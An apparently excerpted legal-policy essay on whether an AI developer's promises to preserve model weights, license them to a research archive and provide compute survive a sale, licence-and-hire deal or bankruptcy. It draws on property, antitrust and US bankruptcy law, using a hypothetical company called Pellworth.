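The archive's escrow terms would do better. After selling its business, Pellworth would have no customers, so the archive could receive its copies about three months later, once the 60-day trigger and the 30 days' notice had run. The buyer would expect this and might demand that the archive give up its rights, or ask Pellworth to keep serving a few customers.

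### Whether a restriction can follow the file

Some promises about land bind later owners. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), the buyer of the garden in London's Leicester Square knew that an earlier owner had promised to keep it as a garden, and the court stopped him from building on it. Lawyers have argued ever since over whether the same rule should apply to movable things.

In *De Mattos v. Gibson* (1858), a case about a chartered ship, an English judge suggested that someone who buys property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should have to respect that contract. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that the buyer of a steamship had to respect a coal company's right to use it each summer, because the buyer had known about that right. Another English judge refused to follow this decision in 1958, and English courts have since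 treated the rule with suspicion.

Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, examined whether restrictions on goods should bind later buyers in "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels" (1928). Land stays in one place, and a restriction on one plot can benefit the neighbours for generations. Goods move quickly from buyer to buyer, and trade would suffer if everyone had to investigate the history of each item. Chafee took the idea seriously, but he didn't think a buyer's knowledge of a restriction should be enough to make it binding.

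In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company uses up its patent rights in an item by selling it, whatever restriction it attaches to the sale. Lexmark had sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products acquired empty cartridges, refilled them and sold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. Lexmark lost, but it could still enforce its contracts with the original customers.

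The case is about patents on goods, so it doesn't decide what happens to a secret file. Some of the objections to restricting goods are also weaker for weights. A company buying a $6bn set of models will spend weeks investigating them, and Pellworth has already published a fingerprint that identifies each one. But the rule for land generally covers only promises not to do something. Even if a court extended that rule to weights, it might stop the buyer from deleting a model but would be unlikely to make the buyer guard the model, maintain the software and admit researchers. The compute promise has no lasting object that a restriction could attach to.

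The archive is much safer with a licence it already holds than with a promise to grant one in five years, which would leave it with only a claim against Pellworth. Under section 205(e) of the federal Copyright Act, a buyer of a copyright takes it subject to any earlier non-exclusive licence that the owner granted in a signed document. Courts apply a similar rule to patents. No statute deals as clearly with trade secrets, but a seller generally can't transfer more rights than it has. Pellworth should therefore grant the licence "from today", as it did in the escrow agreement.

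If Pellworth had declared itself trustee of some weights, a buyer that knew of the trust would also have to respect it. But a buyer that paid for the weights without knowing of the trust, or having reason to know of it, could take them free of the trust. This is another reason to use an independent trustee.

### Negotiated Data Solutions

The FTC once made the later owner of a technology honour a licensing promise made by an earlier owner. In 1994 a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, was preparing a faster version of Ethernet, the technology that connects most office computers by cable. The committee wanted new equipment to work with old. National Semiconductor offered its NWay technology, for which it had applied for a patent, and promised in a letter of 7 June to license it for a single payment of $1,000 to anyone who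 asked. The committee could have chosen a rival technology or left out the compatibility feature, but it chose NWay because of that promise, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008). The IEEE published the standard in 1995.

National obtained two American patents in 1997 and transferred them the next year to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by its former employees. National had given Vertical a copy of the letter, and Vertical's outside patent lawyer, Alan Loudermilk, acknowledged in writing that several patents might be "encumbered". The transfer agreement contained the same acknowledgment.

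In 2001 Vertical started looking for new revenue. The following March it told the IEEE that its own terms, with "reasonable" royalties, would replace National's. By then manufacturers couldn't easily abandon NWay, because their products had to work with equipment already in use. Vertical demanded licences from them and sued several. In late 2003 it passed the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), which Loudermilk owned and ran. N-Data refused to grant licences for $1,000 and threatened or sued companies that wouldn't pay far more.

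In January 2008 the FTC voted three to two to accept a settlement. The majority considered N-Data's conduct an unfair method of competition because N-Data was exploiting companies that had no practical alternative. It also considered the conduct an unfair act or practice, which the FTC Act defines as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. For the second theory, the FTC relied on its earlier case against Orkin, a pest-control company that had sold lifetime contracts at a fixed yearly fee and later raised the fee.

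Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2008), N-Data couldn't enforce the patents against a company until it had offered that company a licence for $1,000. If the company didn't accept within 120 days, N-Data could sue, but usually had to offer a licence for $35,000 when it did. N-Data also had to honour the licence terms that earlier owners of its patents had promised to other standards bodies.

The order also allowed N-Data to transfer the NWay patents only as a group, to a single buyer that agreed in writing to the order and to every licence granted under it. N-Data had to file that agreement with the FTC at least 30 days before the transfer, and give the same notice of its own merger or dissolution. The FTC made the order final in September 2008, for twenty years.

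The facts were less clear than this account suggests. Majoras pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008) that the IEEE had published Vertical's new terms without objecting to the higher price. She added that nobody had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until after that, and that only one company had paid materially more. In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008), the three commissioners in the majority rejected one dissenter's version of the facts. But if Majoras was right about the payments, most of the threatened harm had not yet happened.

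N-Data settled without admitting that it had broken the law. Kovacic (2008) noted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that the company had indicated it wouldn't fight the case. No court ruled on the FTC's theories, so the case is weak authority against a buyer with the money to defend itself.

### How far the case reaches AI promises

According to Competition Policy International, the FTC tied the promise to the patents and not just to the company that made it. Applying the same reasoning to model weights would be very useful to the public, but the FTC carefully limited that reasoning. Breaking a commitment was not enough by itself. It also mattered that National had made the promise to win a place in a standard, that the industry had relied on it, and that companies could no longer switch to an alternative.

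An AI developer's promise could meet these conditions. Suppose Pellworth persuaded makers of medical devices to adopt one of its models as their common standard by promising a permanent licence for $1,000, and regulators then approved only devices that used that model. If a company bought Pellworth knowing of the promise and demanded $1m from each manufacturer, it would be in much the same position as N-Data.

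Pellworth's actual promises are less like those in the FTC's case. Researchers may be disappointed if a new owner deletes an old model, but most of them will have paid nothing and can study something else. A laboratory that had hired staff because of the promised chip-hours could prove that it had relied on them, but not that the whole industry was locked in. The most relevant part of the FTC's argument is that contract remedies may fail when the injured companies are numerous and have no contract with the patent owner. Under most holding commitments, the public likewise has no contract with the developer.

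A regulator's willingness to bring such a case also depends on who leads the agency. In 2022 the FTC withdrew an earlier limit on how it used its power over unfair competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) argues that the agency's unclear criteria discourage legitimate competition. State law offers another route, which might help a university that has no contract. Kovacic, urging caution, warned that many states interpret their own unfair-practice laws in light of FTC decisions, and that some let private parties sue for triple damages.

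### Licensing the models and hiring the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft took over most of what made Inflection AI valuable without buying the company. It hired two of Inflection's co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650m, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its weights and its status as a public benefit corporation, and turned to selling AI services to businesses under a new chief executive.

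A typical change-of-control clause takes effect if someone acquires more than half of a company's voting shares, merges with it, or buys substantially all of its assets. Microsoft did none of these things in its deal with Inflection, according to the reported terms. If Inflection had promised a university a copy of its weights on a change of control, the university would probably have received nothing.

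Nvidia's deal with the chip company Groq in December 2025 was much larger, and press accounts differ on how to describe it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* calls it a deal to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* calls it a $20bn purchase of assets. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says Nvidia "bought Groq" and hired its chief executive. Groq announced a non-exclusive licence and said it would continue as an independent company. If Groq's description is right, a clause triggered by the sale of substantially all assets might not apply, even though the reported price was nearly three times Groq's valuation that September.

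A deal like this would leave both of Pellworth's contracts in force but make them much less useful. Pellworth would still have to keep its weights, but the engineers who knew how to run the old models would work for someone else. As long as Pellworth served a few customers, the archive couldn't rely on the 60-day trigger. If Pellworth's computing fell from 100,000 chips to 5,000, the council's 2% would fall from 2,000 chips to 100 without Pellworth breaking any promise.

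Competition law can treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team, together with the licence, counted as a merger. British law covers the acquisition of part of a business's activities, and the authority decided that the team and its know-how met that test. It then cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. A private contract can also cover such deals, but the parties have to write in a similarly broad definition.

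### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

A buyer sometimes makes a new promise to reassure people who depended on the old owner. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers share more than three million models, for $12.93bn. About $11.9bn would go to shareholders and up to $1bn to a staff retention programme, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face*. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

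In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips, and not require users to use Nvidia's computing power. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the aim was to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", as DW reported.

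Part of Huang's promise is quite definite, since a judge could easily tell whether Hugging Face had started to require Nvidia chips. But Nvidia could favour its own chips without requiring them, for example by releasing new features for them six months before releasing those features for other companies' chips. Huang also gave no end date and named nobody who could enforce the promise, so a developer who relied on it would have little more basis to sue than Pellworth's readers have.

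The software company Artificial Studio (2026) reports that Nvidia also committed in a securities filing to keep Hugging Face's site open in line with its existing practices. Investors can sue if misleading statements in such a filing cause them to lose money, which gives Nvidia a reason to be careful, but the filing doesn't give developers a contract.

Nvidia's promise would be much stronger if a competition authority made it a condition of the deal. According to NDTV, the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental channel for distributing AI, although its questions may lead to no action. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard, the European Commission required it to offer free ten-year licences for streaming Activision's games through rival services, monitored by an independent trustee. A similar condition could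 specify what equal treatment of rival chips means, how long it lasts and who checks compliance.

A sale threatens Hugging Face's hosting service more than the models on it. The new owner can't recall copies already downloaded, and the models' licences usually come from their developers. But noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out that Hugging Face's widely used software library has the site's address built in as the default source. If the site closed or began to charge, many programs would stop finding their models until somebody redirected them to another copy.

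### Wording that covers a transfer

Pellworth can close most of these gaps while it is still independent, by adding a clause to both research contracts:

> A "Transfer" means any of the following, in one step or several: (a) a person or group gains more than half of Pellworth's votes or the power to appoint most of its directors; (b) Pellworth takes part in any merger, whether or not it survives; (c) Pellworth sells or exclusively licenses the weights of a Released Model; (d) Pellworth licenses those weights to a company that hires more than a quarter of its technical staff within a year; or (e) Pellworth moves its model development or most of its computing work to another company in its group. Pellworth will give the Archive and the Council 60 days' notice of a Transfer and obtain their written consent. They may refuse only if the recipient has not signed a deed taking on both contracts,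 or clearly could not afford to perform them. The deed must require the recipient to obtain the same deed from anyone to whom it makes a Transfer. After a Transfer, the Council's yearly hours will not fall below their average for the previous three years. If a Transfer takes place without the deed, Pellworth will within ten days complete the escrow deposit for every Released Model and pay the cost of the Council's remaining hours to an independent trustee.

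The definition covers all four kinds of deal, including a reverse triangular merger. Paragraph (d) targets deals like Inflection's. Its staff threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a licensee could stay just below it or wait thirteen months to hire the rest. A judge might treat a planned delay as one of "several" steps, but would need evidence of the plan. Paragraph (e) and the minimum number of hours prevent a group from reducing its commitment by moving the work elsewhere.

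The limits on refusing consent are a concession to investors. An unlimited veto would let the archive block a sale that Pellworth badly needed, or demand money for its approval. The archive mainly needs a solvent new owner that has accepted the contracts. OpenAI's foundation has a broader power to approve mergers and major sales, but its consent doesn't depend on the buyer accepting any obligation to researchers.

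Pellworth's contract can't stop stockholders from selling their shares to a buyer who signs nothing. This is why the clause ends with duties that Pellworth can carry out itself. If twenty years of the compute promise remained, at $52.5m a year and the 4% return assumed for the compute trust, the payment would be

$52.5m × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) / 0.04 ≈ $713m.

Most buyers would rather sign the deed. An American court should be willing to enforce the payment, because it matches the cost of buying the computing hours elsewhere.

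Pellworth should also make sure buyers know about the contracts, since an unaware buyer is the hardest to bind. It could list both agreements in its public filings and name the archive in the record that holds each model's fingerprint. Any purchase agreement should repeat the terms so that the buyer can't later claim to have missed them.

The duty to pass on the deed matters because the first buyer may not keep what it buys. The NWay patents changed hands twice in about five years. The owners of the Qt software accepted a similar restriction on transfers, and KDE's rights lasted through several sales. The N-Data order also kept the NWay patents together. Pellworth's deed should likewise keep each model's weights, code and licences together, because a buyer of the weights alone might be unable to run them. This wording may not hold if Pellworth goes bankrupt, since a judge can sometimes sell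 a company's property free of other people's claims.

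## Insolvency and what creditors can reach

Pellworth's creditors are entitled to the value of what Pellworth owns, but not to what belongs to others. If the company files for bankruptcy with $30bn of assets and $44bn of debts, the creditors will examine everything it has done for the public and argue that it still owns the weights.

### What goes into the estate

The filing creates the estate. Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2011), the estate receives every legal or equitable interest the debtor has in property at that moment, "wherever located and by whomever held". A legal interest is formal title, and an equitable interest is the right to benefit from the property. A company normally has both in its property, but a trustee has only the title, so only the title enters the estate under section 541(d). If Pellworth had validly declared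 itself trustee of some weights, its estate couldn't sell them to pay Pellworth's debts.

In *Begier v. IRS* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered taxes that an airline had withheld from its employees' wages and collected from its passengers. In the months before it filed for bankruptcy in July 1984, the airline paid the tax authorities $695,000 from a separate account and $946,434 from its general funds. The bankruptcy trustee, who managed the airline's estate, tried to recover what it had paid in the 90 days before the filing, because bankruptcy law often cancels payments that favour one creditor during that period. The Court ruled against him because the airline had held the tax money in trust for the government, so other creditors had never had a claim to it, even where the airline had mixed it with its own money.

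A private trust would be less likely to survive that kind of mixing. The tax statute creates a trust over an "amount" of money, not over specific dollars, but the Court noted that an ordinary trust doesn't exist until its creator has identified particular property. Pellworth's 2% of future chip-hours doesn't identify any particular property.

English law applies the same principle strictly. In *Re Goldcorp Exchange* (1994), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council, customers had paid a dealer for gold that it offered to store for them. The dealer had never separated most customers' gold from its own stock. When it failed, those customers owned no gold, and a bank with security over the dealer's assets had first claim on them. In *Re Kayford* (1975), by contrast, a struggling mail-order company had put its customers' advance payments into a separate account, and the court held that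 this money was in trust for the customers.

A clause that transfers the weights to the public if Pellworth becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy wouldn't keep them out of the estate either. Under section 541(c), the debtor's property enters the estate despite any term that would take it away for those reasons.

### Applying the rule to weights and chips

| What exists when Pellworth files | What its estate gets |
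|---|---|
| Weights on Pellworth's servers, covered only by the website promise | Full ownership |
| Weights on Pellworth's servers, under a valid trust | Title only |
| A copy that an independent trustee owns | Nothing in that copy |
| A copy with an escrow agent | Whatever ownership Pellworth kept |
| Chips that Pellworth owns | Full ownership, subject to any loan secured on them |
| Chips that Pellworth leases | The right to use them under the lease |
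| Cloud capacity | Pellworth's rights under the contract |

Who owns a file matters much more than where it is stored. If Pellworth owns the escrow agent's copy, that copy enters the estate even if it is kept on another continent. The archive then has to rely on its licence and the escrow contract. If Pellworth has transferred a copy outright to an independent trustee, the estate keeps Pellworth's own copy and whatever rights the company retained. The estate can sell these, but the buyer won't acquire the trustee's copy.

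Keeping a trust's weights on Pellworth's servers would still be risky. A bankruptcy filing halts debt collection, and that halt can also protect property the debtor doesn't own. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Mississippi ruled that a debtor's possession and use of a piece of equipment were enough to protect it, even though the debtor had no title to it. An archive with weights on Pellworth's servers would probably need the court's permission to collect them, and would have to prove which files belonged to the trust while Pellworth's staff were leaving and its servers were perhaps being switched off.

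In California, an old rule can let creditors ignore a transfer of physical goods if the former owner keeps possession and nobody gives public notice. If Pellworth gave a trustee 2,000 chips but left them in its own data centre, the trustee would need to give that notice or move the chips.

Leases need checking too, because a contract called a lease may really be a loan. If Pellworth had to make every payment and could then buy the chips for $1, a court would normally treat Pellworth as the owner and the leasing company as a lender. The chips would enter the estate, and a leasing company that hadn't registered its claim could lose its priority. In a genuine lease, the leasing company still owns the chips, and the estate can use them only for the rest of the lease and has to pay rent.

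### Attacking the trust itself

Creditors who wanted the weights would look for signs that Pellworth never meant to give up the weights. They might find that it had listed them as its own assets in its accounts, offered them to lenders, or let engineers retrain the trust's copy. A signed deed, a named trustee and a fingerprint for each file would rebut most of this evidence.

Section 544(a) of *Title 11* of the U.S. Code helps the bankruptcy trustee with such attacks by giving the trustee the rights of a creditor who obtained a court-ordered claim over all the debtor's property on the day of the filing. *The Strong-Arm Power on Steroids* explains that no such creditor has to exist. It also makes no difference what the trustee or the real creditors knew. The power is mainly useful against people who should have registered a right and didn't.

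Section 544(a) is less dangerous to a properly made trust over weights. A creditor with a court-ordered claim can usually take only what the debtor really owns. A buyer who pays for property without knowing of a trust can take it free of the trust, but section 544(a) gives the bankruptcy trustee that buyer's position only for land and buildings, not for weights.

Section 541 also leaves out any power that the debtor can use only for someone else's benefit. If the trust deed let Pellworth choose which researchers to admit, Pellworth's creditors couldn't take over that power and sell admission.

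### Loans secured on chips and weights

Even a genuine trust doesn't override security that a lender already holds over the assets. Suppose Pellworth borrows $24bn in 2028 and gives the lenders security over all its assets, then transfers its weights to a trustee in 2030 without their consent. Pellworth no longer owns the weights, but they generally remain subject to the lenders' security.

Lenders already accept AI chips as security. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, arranged a $2.3bn loan secured on Nvidia chips in August 2023 and a $7.5bn loan led by Blackstone in May 2024. More recent deals often put the chips in a separate company that leases them to the developer, as with Anthropic's Broadcom chips. If the leasing company defaults, lenders can take its chips without waiting for the developer to fail. Anthropic couldn't place those chips in trust for researchers, because it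 would never own them.

It is harder to tell how much lenders rely on weights, because most loan agreements are private and a loan secured on "all assets" can cover weights without mentioning them. A lender to a Delaware company normally registers its claim in Delaware. For a registered copyright, it also has to record the claim at the US Copyright Office. Since nobody knows whether copyright covers weights, a careful lender would file in both places where it could. Newer rules in American commercial law also let a lender protect its claim on some digital assets by controlling them, but that control must be exclusive, which is difficult to show for a file that anyone with access can copy.

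*AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, treats two questions as basic for anyone lending to an AI company in Chapter 11: whether the company owns its AI assets, and whether a lender can take security over them. A company that has adapted another developer's model may own very little it can pledge. The article excludes companies that develop and provide their own models, such as Pellworth. Pellworth's ownership is simpler, but a lender would still want to know whether its training data licences restrict a sale of the weights.

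Weights are also worse collateral than chips, since a leak or a better model can quickly destroy their value. Lenders have little experience to guide them. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports "virtually no bankruptcy cases of AI assets" as of June 2026. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a software company, mostly concerned allegations that it had exaggerated its use of AI, and it settled little about who owns a model or what a lender can take.

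Pellworth's lenders might therefore value its weights at much less than $6bn when deciding how much to lend. That would make it easier to get their consent to a trust over the older models. Pellworth should ask for that consent before it signs the loan, because afterwards the lenders can charge for it or refuse.

### Gifts that creditors can undo

Even if Pellworth transfers the weights early and with its lenders' consent, unsecured creditors may argue that it gave away property it needed to pay them. Section 548 of Title 11 of the U.S. Code lets a bankruptcy trustee undo some transfers made in the two years before the filing. It covers transfers intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. It also covers honest gifts if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in financial trouble, which includes being insolvent already, becoming insolvent because of the gift,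 or being left by it with unreasonably little capital.

Suppose Pellworth had $44.5bn of assets and $44bn of debts when it put $908m into a trust to buy thirty years of computing power. The gift would have made Pellworth insolvent by turning a $500m surplus into a $408m shortfall, so creditors could challenge it without proving bad intent.

Congress protects many charitable gifts from this kind of attack, but only gifts of cash or financial instruments made by individuals, usually up to 15% of the donor's yearly income. Pellworth is a corporation, so the exception wouldn't cover even a small cash gift from it to a university. Pellworth's status as a public benefit corporation makes no difference.

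A contract can provide better protection than a gift. If an archive tests Pellworth's models in return for a copy of each one, the archive has given value for the weights. The Code also counts payment of an existing debt as value, so a contract that Pellworth signed while solvent could support later deliveries, even if it had since become insolvent. But a delivery in the 90 days before bankruptcy might count as favouring the archive over other creditors, the type of claim the trustee brought in *Begier*. General goodwill from helping researchers would be a weak answer to that claim, or to a claim that Pellworth received too little for the weights, because creditors can't be paid with goodwill.

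State law often reaches further back than the two-year limit. Section 544(b) lets the bankruptcy trustee use the rights that an actual unsecured creditor has under state law, and *Enhancing the Estate* describes this as a common way around that limit. California and Delaware generally allow four years. Some courts also let the trustee use the rights of the federal tax authorities, who may have ten years.

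| Type of transfer | How far back the claim usually reaches |
|---|---|
| Payment favouring one creditor | 90 days, or a year if the creditor is an insider |
| Gift while in financial trouble, under federal law | Two years |
| The same gift under California or Delaware law | Four years |
| Transfer intended to hinder creditors | Two years under federal law, four or more under state law |
| Transfer intended to hinder creditors, to a trust that also benefits the debtor | Ten years |

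Suppose Pellworth, an AI developer, gives an archive one model every July from 2029 to 2035 and files for bankruptcy in January 2036. Creditors could reach the 2034 and 2035 gifts under federal law, and those from 2032 and 2033 under state law, but only if Pellworth's finances failed the legal test when it made each gift. The gifts from 2029 to 2031 would normally be safe unless Pellworth made them to keep the weights from its creditors.

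The ten-year rule gives Pellworth a reason not to make itself a beneficiary. If the deed let the company reclaim surplus money or use the trust's weights commercially, creditors might argue that the rule applied. They would still have to prove that Pellworth meant to hinder them.

The two years may also start later than the date on the deed. Section 548 generally treats a transfer as complete only when a later good-faith buyer could no longer acquire better rights than the recipient. If Pellworth declared a trust in 2029 but kept the only copy of the weights, creditors could argue that a buyer could have taken them free of the trust at any time before the filing. If that argument succeeded, the transfer would count as happening just before the filing, when Pellworth was plainly insolvent. Handing a copy to an independent trustee on the first day largely avoids the argument.

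Under the federal rules, the party challenging a gift has to prove that the company was insolvent, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Proving intent takes stronger evidence. Pellworth could make its gifts harder to challenge by getting an independent valuation of its assets and debts before each large transfer. The valuation should allow for a fall in the price of AI companies, because a developer that looks rich in a boom may have been close to insolvency.

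A court that undoes a gift can order the recipient to return the property or pay its value. An archive could return its copy of the weights and delete any others. If Pellworth had published the weights, no court order could make them secret again, and creditors would probably sue the directors who approved publication.

### What each right costs the creditors

If the public had no enforceable right, Pellworth's unsecured creditors would recover 30 cents on the dollar. A public right reduces this by an amount that depends on the right's form. The figures below leave out bankruptcy costs, which also reduce what unsecured creditors recover.

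| What the public has | Left after the lenders | Unsecured claims | Paid per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing enforceable | $6bn | $20bn | 30 cents |
| A $1bn claim for damages | $6bn | $21bn | 28.6 cents |
| A research copy outside the estate | $5bn | $20bn | 25 cents |
| All the weights outside the estate | Nothing | $20bn | Nothing |

With a damages claim, the public shares the $6bn with the other creditors and receives about $286m but no weights. This reduces the other creditors' total recovery by the same amount, which is less than five per cent.

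A research copy costs the other creditors more. The estate can still sell Pellworth's own copy, but a buyer might pay $1bn less because the researchers' copy could leak. The creditors would then get $5bn. The $1bn reduction is an assumption, and it would be much smaller for a collection of five-year-old models.

If all the weights are outside the estate, the remaining $24bn goes to the lenders and the unsecured creditors get nothing. Those unsecured creditors would have $6bn to gain by overturning the trust, so they could justify spending a great deal on lawyers. A judge would also hear from suppliers who went unpaid while the company gave away its most valuable invention.

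The lenders have little reason to fight in any of these cases, because Pellworth's other assets cover their debt exactly. That could change quickly if chip prices fell. If the other assets brought in only $18bn, the lenders would need all $6bn of the weights' value to recover their money, and the unsecured creditors would get nothing even without a trust. But if the lenders had failed to register their claim on the weights, the bankruptcy trustee could cancel it. The lenders' $6bn shortfall would then join the $20bn of unsecured debts, and all unsecured creditors, including the lenders, would receive about 23 cents on the dollar.

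### The Detroit Institute of Arts

Detroit's bankruptcy nearly tested a public trust over an art collection. The city owned the Detroit Institute of Arts, and The Bond Buyer's *Detroit Art Off-Limits, Says AG* put the value of the museum's collection at more than $1bn. The city's emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, warned in 2013 that creditors might go after the art.

Michigan's attorney general, Bill Schuette, responded on 13 June with *Opinion No. 7272* (2013). He concluded that Detroit held the collection in charitable trust for the people of Michigan and couldn't sell any of it to pay the city's debts. The city filed for bankruptcy five weeks later. An attorney general's opinion doesn't bind a federal judge. Neher (2013) reported in *AG Schuette says he'll defend DIA collection in bankruptcy court* that Schuette was ready to defend his view before the bankruptcy judge, but that it was uncertain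 how much weight the opinion would carry.

The creditors argued that the city owned the art outright. The museum's private founders had given the original collection to the city in 1919, and the city had later bought many works with its own money. No single deed put the whole collection in trust. Schuette's side could point to the museum's charitable origins and to generations of donors who had given works for the public to see. This argument would probably have been strongest for works that came with written conditions and weakest for those the city had bought.

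The parties settled in 2014, before any trial on whether the trust existed. Foundations, the state and the museum's supporters agreed to provide more than $800m over twenty years towards the city's pensions. The art would go to a nonprofit corporation for the benefit of residents of the city and state, and Schuette approved the deal because it was consistent with his opinion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Michigan Attorney General Approves Deal to Protect Art in Detroit Bankruptcy*.

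Pellworth's archive could try to settle in the same way. If the creditors had a 30% chance of recovering $1bn by overturning the research copy, their claim would be worth about $300m before legal costs, and donors could offer that sum to end the case. But Detroit's creditors had less power than Pellworth's would, because they had no secured claim on the art and a court can't force a bankrupt city to sell its property. Raising money to rescue old AI models might also be harder than raising it for paintings by Bruegel and Van Gogh.

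However, Detroit had to choose between selling a work of art and keeping it, while Pellworth's estate can sell a model and leave a copy with the archive. That gives both sides in Pellworth's case more room to compromise.

### When a nonprofit owns the weights or the company

A developer with a nonprofit parent has another protection against creditors. Under section 303(a) of the U.S. Code's bankruptcy title, they can't force a corporation into bankruptcy unless it is "a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". Pellworth is a business with a public purpose, so this rule wouldn't protect it.

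Charging for services doesn't automatically remove a nonprofit's protection from being forced into bankruptcy. In *In re MAEDC Mesa Ridge, LLC* (2005), four contractors tried to force a nonprofit housing organisation into bankruptcy in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas. The organisation ran a 220-unit block of flats much as a commercial landlord would. The court looked at the organisation's legal form and then at what it did. It only provided low-income housing under federal rules, and any profit went to its charitable parent. The court held that creditors couldn't force either organisation into bankruptcy. It distinguished an older case in which a supposed educational association had spent 90% of its time on profit-making activities.

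Under this test, creditors probably could not force the OpenAI Foundation into bankruptcy, although a creditor could argue that its main activity is controlling a business. If OpenAI Group became insolvent, its creditors could force it into bankruptcy and reach its weights, and the Foundation's shares in it would probably be worthless.

Despite the protection, creditors can still sue the nonprofit in an ordinary court and seize its assets, and a lender can enforce any security the nonprofit has given. A charity can also choose to file for bankruptcy. If it files under Chapter 11, a court can't convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation unless the charity asks.

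Under section 541(f) of the Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can transfer property to an ordinary company only on the conditions that would have applied outside bankruptcy. If state law required the charity to notify the attorney general before such a sale, it must still do so after filing for bankruptcy. The rule doesn't protect weights that belong to a for-profit subsidiary.

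The weights would be better protected if a separate nonprofit owned them from the start and licensed them to Pellworth. Pellworth's estate would then include the licence but not the weights. Pellworth's creditors might ask the court to treat the two organisations as one, especially if they shared staff, bank accounts and directors. In *Owens Corning* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware allowed this only in extreme cases, such as when creditors had dealt with the companies as a single entity or their finances were hopelessly mixed. Another appeals court held in 2018 that creditors of the Catholic archdiocese of Saint Paul and Minneapolis couldn't bring its parishes and schools into its bankruptcy this way. The parishes and schools were nonprofits, and combining them would have got around the ban on forcing nonprofits into bankruptcy.

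The nonprofit would still need enough money to guard the weights after Pellworth stopped paying for its licence. It should also avoid guaranteeing Pellworth's loans, because a guarantee would give the lender a direct claim on the property the arrangement was meant to protect.

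## Insolvency and what becomes of promises, licences and sale conditions

Suppose Pellworth files for Chapter 11 in January 2036 with both of its research contracts still in force. The archive has a standby licence and escrow agreement, and the research council has a right to 2% of Pellworth's chip-hours for another twenty years.

The bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts debt collection and most lawsuits against the company. A judge can punish anyone who knowingly ignores it. If Pellworth had missed the last quarter's hours, the council would need the bankruptcy court's permission to sue for them. Governments can still enforce regulatory laws during the stay, but they can't use this exception to collect a money judgment. California's attorney general could therefore ask a court, without that permission, to stop Pellworth from misleading the public.

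### Keeping or rejecting the contract

Section 365 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets Pellworth keep or reject an "executory" contract, with the court's approval. According to a Senate report on the section, the term has no precise definition but generally covers contracts under which both sides still have duties to perform. Both research contracts probably qualify, because the archive must guard the weights and the council must submit jobs. If the recipient of a promise has no duties left, Pellworth can stop performing without rejecting the contract, and the recipient has a claim for damages.

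In Chapter 11 the company's own managers usually make the choice, and they can wait until the court confirms a reorganisation plan. The council can ask the judge to set an earlier deadline. In Chapter 7 the law treats the contract as rejected if the bankruptcy trustee does nothing for 60 days.

To keep the council's contract, Pellworth would have to make up for past breaches and show that it could perform in future. It could then transfer the contract to a buyer that could also perform, usually even if the contract forbade transfers. This would be the best outcome for the council, but few buyers would want a contract that costs $52.5m a year and brings in no revenue.

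Rejection counts as a breach just before the filing, so the council would be an unsecured creditor. It could claim about $713m for twenty years of promised hours. After the secured lenders took their share, Pellworth would pay unsecured creditors about 29 cents on the dollar, which would give the council $207m before bankruptcy costs. That would buy roughly four years of the promised hours.

Pellworth's other creditors would argue that even this is too much, because under the contract Pellworth owes 2% of the hours it uses, and a failing Pellworth might have used very few. The contract's transfer clause sets a minimum number of hours, but it applies only after a sale or similar deal. The council should therefore ask for a fixed yearly minimum that applies whatever happens to Pellworth's business.

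### Why a licence survives

A licence already granted is much better protected. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, if a bankrupt owner rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can treat the licence as ended or keep its rights as they stood immediately before the filing, for the rest of the licence's term. Congress added the section in 1988 after *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), in which a federal appeals court held that a company lost its right to use a metal-coating process when the bankrupt owner rejected the licence. The ruling had alarmed companies that had built products on licensed technology. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, as Morgan Lewis notes, so secret weights should qualify even if copyright doesn't cover them.

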